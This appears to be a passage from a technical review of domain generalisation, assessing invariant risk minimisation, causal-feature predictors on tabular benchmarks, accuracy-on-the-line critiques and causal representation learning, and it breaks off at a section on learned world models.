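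Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a rule for how many samples ordinary training on pooled data needs from each domain. The number falls as the number of domains grows, down to a fixed minimum. But the proof assumes that one classifier trained on all the domains fits them at least as well as separate classifiers trained on each, when the opposite is true. If two domains label the same inputs in opposite ways, no single classifier can do well in both, however many samples there are.

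### Where the penalty has helped

Invariant risk minimisation has done much better in some tests on text classification. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, added shortcuts to three datasets, mostly by inserting telltale words. The shortcut was either caused by the label, linked to it by a hidden common cause, or linked to it by how examples were selected. Its correlation with the label was stronger in one training environment than in the other (typically 90% agreement against 70%) and was reversed in the test data. The table shows test accuracy with ordinary training and then with invariant risk minimisation.

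| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

Accuracy on data like the training data fell by 2 to 12 points. Even a small difference between the two environments often helped, and test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

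The method also worked on a real-world shortcut, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. The researchers resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link in testing. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, where the rest of the text gives fewer clues.

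Actors' names in film reviews were harder to handle. The researchers added Morgan Freeman's name mostly to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones, changing 5% of all reviews. With λ = 10, overall test accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%.

The set-up explains much of the difference from DomainBed. Each experiment had one main shortcut, whose strength varied between the training environments while the real task stayed the same. The researchers froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. With 768 weights for a two-way choice, that layer couldn't memorise tens of thousands of texts, so the training error stayed high enough for the penalty to matter. They didn't test networks in which every layer was trained.

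Naturally occurring environments may not vary in the right way. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Yana Dranker and colleagues found little benefit from using genres of writing as environments, but more from building environments that differed in a known bias. Someone who can build such environments usually knows the shortcut and may be able to remove it more directly, for example by deleting the actors' names or balancing the data.

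## Do predictors built on causal features do better in new domains?

Invariance methods are designed to find the stable features from data. When experts already know which features are causes, a simpler option is to train an ordinary model on those features alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tried this on 16 real prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* and found no task where it helped.

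### Sixteen real tasks

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each involves predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes, earns a high income or voted in a presidential election. The new domain might be another region, school or type of health insurance. Fourteen of the tasks come from Gardner, Popović and Schmidt's *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

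Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They were strict about what counted as *causal*: the feature had to affect the target almost certainly, and an effect in the other direction had to be hard to argue for. A wider group, *arguably causal*, adds features that may also be affected by the target and features that are plausible but uncertain causes. For diabetes, where the domains are racial groups, the sorting looks like this:

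| Group | Main features | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking | They affect the risk of diabetes |
| Added in the arguably causal group | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health | They affect the risk, but people with diabetes may also change their habits, gain weight or become distressed |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | Diabetes makes them more likely |

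They trained up to 23 kinds of model on each group and on all the features together, trying 50 settings for each kind. They chose the settings using only data from the training domains.

Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. On all 16 tasks, models that used the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those that used the strictly causal features.

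The strictly causal models didn't hold their accuracy better in the new domain either. On seven tasks, the models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop. The causal models had a smaller drop only in predicting deaths in hospital, where they gave nearly every patient the most common answer. They nearly always gave the most common answer on seven of the 16 tasks, so even a small drop would have been weak evidence that they generalise well.

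Five tasks had anti-causal features. Predictors using only these features did no better in the training domains than always giving the most common answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks. A feature can be informative without improving accuracy on its own. Roughly 87% of people in the diabetes training data don't have the disease, so a feature such as high blood pressure can double someone's risk without changing the best yes-or-no guess. Combined with other features, it may push the risk above 50% and change that guess.

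Nastl and Hardt found that methods designed to find causes gave no advantage. They tried five causal learning methods, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which tests every set of features, found causes on only one of six tasks. Another algorithm, PC, found causes on four of 14 tasks, but it listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

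To check whether they had misclassified any features, Nastl and Hardt removed single features from the causal groups and also tried 500 random sets of features per task. Only one task, predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer a question correctly, had sets that clearly outperformed using all the features. Leaving out the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved the predictions, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of success. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result. Perhaps schools teach the skills at different times, so the same topic is easy in one school and new in another.

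They conclude that data like these are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, but they don't claim to have refuted the theory. They think advocates of causal methods should now provide real datasets where the methods succeed. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

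### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied by examining how each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. They took the measurements from Nastl and Hardt's appendix and chose three tasks where the causal predictors had done especially badly. The relation had changed the most for several features labelled causal, including race and place of birth in predicting income, and age in predicting public health insurance. It had hardly changed for many non-causal features.

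Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured common causes. The result could also arise because these measurements take one feature at a time, whereas in theory the target is stable given *all* its causes together. Suppose age and smoking both cause an illness. The illness will be more common among 50-year-olds in a region with more smokers, even if both effects are the same everywhere.

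They also ran a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1 in the new domain, a regression on all the features beats one on x alone. If s becomes −1, the regression on x wins. For instance, if the noise and the r term each have variance 1 and r is independent of x, the causal predictor's mean squared error is 2 in both cases, while the other's rises from 1 to 5.

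This restores the causal predictor's advantage, but the advantage depends on which relation changes in the simulation, not on which feature is causal. If the equation is read as a structural causal model, r and x are both causes of y. If the coefficient of x had reversed instead, x would have been the feature to drop.

In their reply to Nastl and Hardt, Machlanski and colleagues concede that choosing features by their causal status does not guarantee good predictions in a new domain. A symptom may remain a reliable sign of an illness in every hospital we care about, and a badly measured cause may be of little use. They argue only that causal predictors do better when the non-causal relations change enough and the causal ones stay the same, which Nastl and Hardt never denied.

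### Accuracy on the line

Could these tasks have revealed a benefit? Across models, accuracy in a new domain often rises almost linearly with accuracy in the training domains. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documented this pattern for image recognition, including satellite photographs and pictures of wildlife. Gardner and colleagues also found it in tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 types of model. Accuracy in the training domains and the change in how common each answer was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new domains.

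The toxin example shows when to expect such a line. Exposure X₁ causes illness Y, and a medical test gives X₂ = cY + n, with c = 1 in training. Three predictors of the form (1 − w)X₁ + wX₂ rely on the test to different degrees.

| Weight on the test, w | Error in training (c = 1) | Error after a mild shift (c = 0.75) | Error after a reversal (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.88 |
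| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 3.50 |

The mild shift leaves the predictors' ranking from training unchanged, while the reversal flips it. A benchmark made up of mild shifts will therefore favour models that use every available correlation.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks can't measure what people use them for. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlations must either reverse in the new domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the toxin example, if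 c stays at 1 and only the test's noise increases, the noise variance must more than triple before the equal-weight average does worse than X₁ alone.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, where no method had clearly beaten ordinary training. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks.

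The same objection applies to most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, since they come from a collection that shows the pattern. It explains why those tasks were unlikely to favour causal features, but it doesn't show that causal features would do better elsewhere. A benchmark that meets the condition is designed so that relying on non-causal features does harm, and a practitioner also needs to know how often real shifts are like that. Gardner and colleagues included only datasets where well-tuned models lost significant accuracy, so the shifts were real, though often modest. On 11 of the 14 tasks that Nastl and Hardt took from them, the models lost less than seven percentage points.

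Averages may also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher accuracy in the original domain had lower accuracy in the new one. Some of these groups contained more than half the test data. An article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, describes an example from the paper in which chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. These results show that a good overall score doesn't guarantee good performance for every kind of patient, but they don't measure how common the problem is in an average patient population, because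 a program that searches for bad groups is likely to find some.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

### Hidden common causes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. In the task of predicting who receives food stamps, a state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and its chance of receiving food stamps, but the data don't include those policies. As in the anchor regression example, a shift in such a hidden cause can make predictions from the recorded causes less accurate. Features that are neither causes nor effects of the target can then help, because they carry information about the hidden cause.

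In one simulation, Y rose with X within every domain but fell with X in the pooled data. Ordinary regression, invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation all learned the wrong direction. Adding each domain's own statistics for X, such as its average and spread, let the regression recover the right direction. Adding a stand-in for the hidden cause improved its predictions further.

The evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift in eight datasets and took the presence of all four as a sign of hidden common causes, but changed mechanisms or selection could produce the same result. Their figures for concept shift are also too high. They measure it as the information the domain adds about the target once the features are known. For a yes-or-no target this can't exceed 1 bit, yet seven of the eight published values are between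 1.8 and 2.2. For food stamps, their other three measurements together imply a value of about 0.05, but the published value is 2.1.

Nastl and Hardt's accuracy figures are more useful. For each of their groups of features, the table shows the average accuracy in new domains of models that use it. These models had randomly chosen settings, so tuned models might score higher.

| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
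|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Neural network trained for the worst group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For the boosted trees, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest gained only another 0.3 points, and three of the other models did slightly worse with them. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore weaker evidence against using causal features than it first appears, because much of the causal predictors' shortfall came from a definition of "cause" so strict that it excluded obesity as a cause of diabetes.

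### Real-data successes in 2026

The most impressive result in favour of causal knowledge comes from *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026), which trained a risk model with causal constraints on data from each of 33 hospitals in turn and tested it at the others. The hospitals were all in the US National Lung Screening Trial. The model beat all eight rival methods for every training hospital, winning all 264 comparisons.

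The constraints also made the predicted risks better calibrated. A calibration slope of 1 means that the predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate. At other hospitals, 28 of the 33 models had slopes between 0.8 and 1.25 with the constraints, compared with eight without them.

The shift was probably moderate, because all the hospitals took part in the same trial. A constrained model trained at one hospital ranked patients elsewhere about as well as unconstrained models trained on data from 32 hospitals. This suggests that the constraints helped partly by preventing overfitting to a small dataset, which would be useful even without a shift.

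*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used causal structure more loosely. Its system builds new features by combining columns of a table and is rewarded for using likely causes, but it can still use the other columns. Across artificial and natural shifts, its performance fell, at best, a quarter as much as that of a similar system without causal guidance. The main analysis assumes no hidden common causes and unchanged mechanisms, so it covers the shifts that suit causal methods best.

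Other recent work also does not restrict models to causal features. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) replaces strict selection with a causal penalty, on the grounds that selection can discard informative biomarkers. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) looks for features that give a low average error and similar errors in every training environment, and reports better predictions on real tabular data after a distribution shift. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) chooses a different set of features for each environment. It warns that requiring a supposed cause in every set can force the model to use it even where it makes predictions worse.

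### What to check before dropping a feature

Before dropping a feature, a practitioner should work out how its relation to the target could change. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays and learned to rely on the chest tubes doctors insert after diagnosis. Patients who still need a diagnosis don't have the tube, so the model should not use it as a feature.

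Sometimes the misleading feature is a cause. Nastl and Hardt describe models from the 1990s that used records from 78 hospitals to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others in the records, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Without asthma as a feature, the model would predict average risk for these patients, though their risk at home may be higher than average. Predicting that risk requires information about treatment, or data on patients treated at home.

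Practitioners with data from several domains can hold out each domain in turn and compare models with and without the doubtful feature. They should compare results for the worst domain and important groups of patients as well as the average. They should also include a model that always gives the most common answer, because a model that has learned almost nothing can look very stable across domains. Even if the results are good, practitioners still need to know how the data arise.

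If the feature stands in for an unrecorded cause, dropping it may make the model less stable, and it would be better to record that cause.

Finally, the problem may lie in how a feature is recorded. Nastl and Hardt cite a study in which models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate when the hospital changed its computer system in 2008. The models stayed surprisingly accurate when the researchers grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity, without discarding the information in them.

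## Can causal variables be recovered from images and other raw data?

The predictors in the last section used features that people had already chosen and named, such as age or blood pressure. A photograph contains only pixels, and no single pixel represents a car's position. Moving the car changes thousands of pixels. A program therefore has to find the variables before anyone can apply causal methods to images, sound or gene readings.

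*Causal representation learning* tries to do this. Researchers assume that the observations x come from latent variables z through an unknown mixing function g:

x = g(z)

The latent variables follow a structural causal model, so some may affect others. The aim is to recover the variables and their causal graph from the observations. Most theorems require g to map different values of z to different images, so that no information about z is lost.

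### Why ordinary photographs are not enough

Suppose that photographs of a lamp differ in only two ways, the lamp's position z₁ and its brightness z₂. The two are independent, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussian variables. A network that uses them can generate the same photographs with the same probabilities by undoing the rotation and then applying g. As with the coin models that produced the same data, we can't distinguish the two descriptions by collecting more examples. But the two descriptions differ in the effects of interventions, since changing u₁ alone alters both position and brightness.

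The problem also affects non-Gaussian variables, because we can reshape any independent continuous variables into Gaussian ones, rotate those, and reshape them back. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent latent variables are not identifiable under a general nonlinear mixing. Ng, Xie and colleagues start from this result in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2025). Francesco Locatello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about *disentanglement*, which means learning a separate variable for each factor in the data. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) describes their result as showing that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general without further assumptions.

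An intervention can rule out the rotation. Suppose someone takes a second set of photographs after shifting the lamp, so that the mean of z₁ rises from 0 to 2 while the distribution of z₂ stays the same. In the rotated description, the mean of u₁ rises to 1.41 and the mean of u₂ falls to −1.41. If we know the intervention acted on only one latent variable, we can reject u₁ and u₂.

A network can find z₁ by learning to tell the two sets of photographs apart. If the sets are equally large, the log-odds that a photograph belongs to the second set are

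log [p₂(z) / p₁(z)] = 2z₁ − 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities in the first and second sets. A network that estimates these odds perfectly has therefore computed the lamp's position, apart from its unit and zero point, although nobody labelled any photograph with it.

With a third latent variable, such as the lamp's height, this intervention would still separate position from the other two. But the learned representation could mix height and brightness by a rotation, so we would need another intervention to separate them.

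### What counts as recovery

No method of this kind can determine which units the variables are measured in or what order they should be listed in. Theorems therefore guarantee recovery only up to stated ambiguities. Together, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) and *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) define the main kinds of ambiguity. The table applies these definitions to a lamp with position p, height h and brightness b.

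| Kind of recovery | What a network might learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Up to relabelling and rescaling | 3b, −p, 0.5h | The order, signs and units |
| Up to relabelling and reshaping | b³, −p, tanh h | Also the shape of each scale |
| In blocks | b³, p + h, p − h | How to separate p from h |
| Up to linear mixing | Three different weighted sums of p, h and b | How to separate any of them |

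Recovery in blocks is enough to change only the brightness, but moving the lamp sideways without raising it requires one of the first two kinds of recovery.

There may also be more than one right set of variables. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance. A network could learn the current and resistance or the voltage and current, and either pair determines the voltage. Which pair is better depends on what we want to do with it.

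Researchers usually measure recovery with the *mean correlation coefficient*. They pair each true variable with a different learned one, choosing the pairs that give the highest average absolute correlation. That average is the score, and a perfect score is 1. The 45-degree rotation scores 0.71, although each learned variable mixes position and brightness equally. Another measure is the R² of a regression that predicts the true variables from the learned ones. The rotation gets a perfect R² of 1 because it loses no information.

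Joshi and colleagues show that the correlation score can be much more misleading than this. If the true variables are strongly correlated with one another, the score approaches 1 even for representations that mix them together. Chance matches can also raise the score when there are many learned variables and few samples. With half as many learned variables as samples, random noise scored 0.83. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random representation.

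### Three ways to find the variables

**Interventions on single variables.** The contrastive method that Simon Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023 is based on telling datasets apart. It needs one dataset without interventions and, for each latent variable, another dataset in which only that variable was intervened on. According to Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, it also assumes that the latent variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise. The mixing can be nonlinear. Under these conditions, the method can recover the variables and the graph.

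These datasets can be hard to obtain. Most of the theorems require every latent variable to be disturbed, but *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that this rarely happens in single-cell experiments, where researchers disturb some genes and measure how the cell responds. The paper's method aims only to separate the factors that respond to the disturbances from the larger part of the cell's state that doesn't.

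**Several views of the same scene.** A video of a car shows its speed and colour, while a sound recording contains information about its speed and engine. If we train a video encoder and a sound encoder to produce matching outputs that retain as much information as possible, they should keep the speed and drop the rest. Dingling Yao and colleagues published a general version of this method in 2024. It allows almost any smooth distribution of the latent variables, but each view has to preserve all the information about the variables that affect it. The method recovers the shared variables as one block, so it isolates a single variable only if two views share only that one.

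**Time series with known actions.** CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from sequences in which someone occasionally acts on the system, and it needs a record of which variable each action changed. It divides its learned variables into groups, one for each true variable and one for everything else, and predicts each group from the previous state and whether an action has just targeted that group. A true variable can have several dimensions, such as an object's position in space. The main restriction is that variables must affect one another only from one time step to the next.

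Video often breaks that restriction. Li and colleagues give the example of human movement, where the state of one joint limits the state of another within the same frame. A network can then predict the next frame well from a mixture of the joints without separating them. They argue that such data require an additional assumption, such as that each variable directly affects only a few others.

Causal variables can sometimes be recovered without interventions. Suppose that position and brightness each range from −1 to 1 and can occur in any combination. On a graph, the possible scenes fill a square. In the rotated coordinates the square becomes a diamond, where an extreme value of u₁ occurs only when u₂ is near zero, so u₁ and u₂ can't occur in every combination. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that the factors can be identified if every combination of them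 is possible and they change the data in directions at right angles to one another. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* recovers each factor only roughly, as one of several ranges, and uses sudden jumps in the density of the data to find the boundaries between ranges.

### Fewer and messier environments

Real environments rarely differ by a clean intervention on one variable. Ng and colleagues argue that a more realistic theory should allow for soft interventions, which leave a variable's parents with some influence on it, for changes to several variables at once, and for not knowing which variables changed. They prove that the whole causal graph is still recoverable under a general smooth mixing function, provided that each latent variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise and the environments vary enough.

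The variables themselves are recovered in a slightly mixed form, since each learned variable may also depend on those of its parents that directly affect all its children. For instance, if altitude affects temperature and temperature affects nothing else, the network could recover altitude cleanly but learn some combination of temperature and altitude in place of temperature. The theorem also requires many environments. Even two latent variables joined by one arrow need eight under its formula, and these environments must differ in ways that cannot cancel out.

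Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that far fewer environments can be enough in a simpler model. If every intervention acts on a single latent variable, the number of environments must grow in proportion to d, the number of latent variables. They prove that about log d environments suffice when each intervention can act on many variables at once, even if nobody knows which variables each one changed. No method can improve on this growth rate, because log d environments are necessary even when all the variables are visible.

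In the model, the measurements X are a linear mixture of the latent variables Z, X = BZ, with no measurement noise. There are usually many more measurements than latent variables. The latent variables follow linear equations, and an intervention holds its targets at a constant value. For every pair of latent variables, one environment must fix the first but not the second, and another must fix the second but not the first.

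With six latent variables, four such environments are enough. There are six ways to choose two environments out of four, so we can fix each variable in a different pair. Ten environments are enough for 252 variables if we fix each one in a different set of five.

The method then works in steps:

1. In each environment, find the directions in which the measurements vary. The fixed variables contribute nothing, so these directions come only from the free ones.
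2. Compare how these sets of directions overlap, which reveals which variables each environment fixed.
3. For each variable, take the environments in which it was free. The only direction they all share is that variable's own column of B.
4. Use B to calculate the latent variables from the measurements.
5. Compare ordinary data under two levels of noise, where the noise of each latent variable must have grown or shrunk by a different factor. This reveals the graph.

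Lee and colleagues also calculate that, apart from a logarithmic factor, four times as many samples halve the error in B. Under an earlier bound for single-variable interventions, halving the error would take sixteen times as many. The minimum strength at which a causal link can be detected grows in proportion to d.

The assumptions are unrealistic for photographs. Pixel values don't change linearly when a lamp moves, and sensor noise makes measurements vary a little in every direction even when a latent variable is fixed. The paper describes experiments that disturb several genes at once as a more natural application.

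### A test with real light

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data they generated to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge instead used an optical bench, a closed tunnel with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Its five inputs are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the values a method should recover.

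The physics is simple. The pixel values rise roughly in line with the lights until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to the angle between them, in proportion to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two angles and β₀ is a small constant for light that always gets through. Reflections around the edge of the image show the position of each filter separately. An ordinary network trained with the right answers could recover all five inputs from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

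Gamella and colleagues tested one method for each of the three routes, and none recovered the inputs consistently. They also ran each method on a noise-free simulation of the bench.

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: mean correlation with the true inputs | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² with the matching input | 0.092 | 0.120 |
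| CITRIS: highest R² with a wrong input | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Each graph error is an arrow that the learned graph misses, wrongly includes or points the wrong way. Five variables form only ten pairs, so with 7.6 errors the learned graphs were mostly wrong. Starting from different random weights also produced very different graphs.

The researchers blame noise for the contrastive method's poor results, suggesting that it may hide the differences between datasets that the method relies on. The lamp dims its lights by switching them on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the sensors add more noise. The method's theory can be extended to simple additive noise, but the strength of the noise in these images depends on the filter angles, and the method's code assumes no noise. Adding similar noise to the simulated images would be a good way to check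 this explanation, because the simulation may also differ from the real bench in other ways.

Noise can't explain the other two failures, since CITRIS and the multi-view method did about as badly on the simulation as on the real data. The multi-view method recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, even though those sensors broke one of its assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although each angle sensor measures its filter's angle almost perfectly. The networks for the angle sensors worked, but the network for the images never extracted the angles. The training procedure was probably at fault, because a network of the same design could extract the angles when trained with the right answers.

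Gamella and colleagues tested only three methods, favouring those with public code. They used the original code where possible and searched widely for good settings, but they can't rule out that another network design would do better. They also chose the causal links between the inputs, so the experiment tests assumptions about how variables produce images rather than about how causes work in nature.

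### CausalVerse

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used realistic simulations to test more complicated scenes. The benchmark has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, and each scene has from three to more than a hundred latent variables. The table gives average scores on three physical scenes and includes a network trained on the true values of the latent variables to show what is achievable.

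| Method | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change (uses differences between domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four unsupervised methods had a high R² but a low correlation. Their networks kept most of the information about the variables but didn't separate them, as in the rotation example. This is expected for contrastive learning and the multi-view method, which are only guaranteed to recover blocks of variables. On two video scenes, none of five methods designed for time series had a mean correlation above 0.26.

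The original scenes didn't meet the assumptions of the sufficient change method. It needs at least 2n + 1 domains, where n is the number of latent variables that differ between domains, and the scenes supplied only four. Its correlation score clearly improved when the researchers generated a version with enough domains. When it was given the wrong domain labels, its R² was −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. This matters in practice because people with real data often have to guess where one domain ends and another begins.

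Other obstacles are unrelated to causal theory. In *Causality meets reality* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, Guangyi Chen says the biggest surprise was how much the resolution of the objects mattered. A method can't recover the speed of a ball that is only a few pixels wide.

Li and colleagues kept the causal part of two methods fixed, varied only the training task, and found that the task also makes a large difference. On images of a ball on a slope, the mean correlation was 0.48 when the network reconstructed the image, 0.62 when it matched two altered copies of the same image, and 0.38 when it filled in hidden parts. On robot videos with 57 latent variables, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.36. Better training could therefore raise the scores substantially without any new theorem, but even the best of these results leave the variables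 badly mixed.

### Do recovered variables help when the data change?

If a network recovered the right variables, a predictor built on them could ignore those whose relationship to the target may change, and it would need little retraining if only a few mechanisms shifted. Both benefits depend on the network still identifying the variables correctly in unfamiliar images.

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) found that disentanglement models did poorly on factor values outside the training range. When the researchers gave the final part of the predictor the true factors instead of the learned ones, it scored an R² above 0.99 on every split of the data, including those that required extrapolation. This suggests that the weak point was the encoder, which turns images into variables, although the final part had an easy task because it only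 had to copy its inputs or reverse their signs.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with images of a robot and a cube. When the cube had a colour the encoder had never seen, better disentanglement was not associated with better predictions. New combinations of familiar values are easier. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), models trained on images where an object's size was correlated with the viewing angle could still handle combinations of the two that were missing from training.

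Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, work out when recovered variables determine what will happen under a new condition. Suppose we have seen cells without treatment, with drug A and with drug B, and want to predict the effect of both drugs together. For each drug, compare the density of the latent variables with and without it:

log p(z | drug) − log p(z | no drug)

The three known conditions determine the fourth if these differences add together, apart from a constant, when we combine the drugs. For example, if A raises the mean of one Gaussian latent variable by 2 and B raises the mean of another by 1, the combination does both. But if the drugs interact, two models can make identical predictions for the known conditions but different ones for the combination. To predict the combination, we therefore need to identify the latent variables and also have a rule that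 connects the new condition to the old ones.

Some methods have produced measured gains, but they did not have to discover the variables. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) start with labelled variables and a known causal graph. Their artificial dataset has two variables, A and B. A determines which blade of a windmill a point lies on, and B determines its distance from the centre. B normally copies A, but in a small part of the training data an intervention sets B at random. Their method, RepLIn, learns a separate set of features for each variable and penalises any dependence between the two sets in the intervened examples, because the intervention has made A and B independent.

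The table shows how accurately three methods predicted A after an intervention on B. RepLIn's figures are for the version that gives intervened examples extra weight.

| Share of training data with interventions | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | 71.8% | 78.4% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 78.6% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 76.9% | 78.2% | 88.5% |

A equals 1 in 60% of cases, so with few interventions ordinary training did no better than always answering 1. Giving intervened examples extra weight without the penalty raised accuracy to 70.2% at the 1% level, so the penalty accounts for only part of RepLIn's gain.

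*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports the best results so far on three of DomainBed's image datasets. Its method, SaCRL, considers three possible causal structures, each of which implies that a different quantity should stay the same across domains. SaCRL measures how badly its features violate each of these conditions and gives the most weight to the condition the features can satisfy while still predicting the label. It learns stable features without trying to recover the latent variables, so its accuracy is not evidence of whether recovering them helps.

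Very few experiments directly test whether recovering causal variables improves prediction in new domains. The optical bench and CausalVerse results above measure recovery, while DomainBed measures accuracy in a new domain. Chen and colleagues note that in real datasets without known causal variables, nobody can tell whether a gain in accuracy comes from finding the causes or from finding better correlations. The disentanglement studies come closest because they measured both recovery and prediction, but their methods don't look for causal links between the factors.

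The optical bench would be well suited to a direct test of whether recovering causal variables helps. Researchers could train models on images in which the red light and one filter angle vary together, then have them predict the angle in images where the two no longer do. If a predictor built on recovered variables beat an ordinary network trained on the same images, and its advantage grew as recovery improved, that would be evidence that recovery helps.

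## Do models trained to simulate an environment predict unfamiliar situations?

Most systems that simulate an environment learn whatever internal description helps them predict what follows an action, and aren't designed to recover the environment's causal variables. They are therefore world models in the sense of next-state predictors. Programs use them to plan, or to train an agent without real trial and error. In both cases, the agent will consider actions that are rare or absent in the training data, and the simulation is useful only if it also predicts the results of those actions correctly.

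### Dreamer: practising inside a learned simulation

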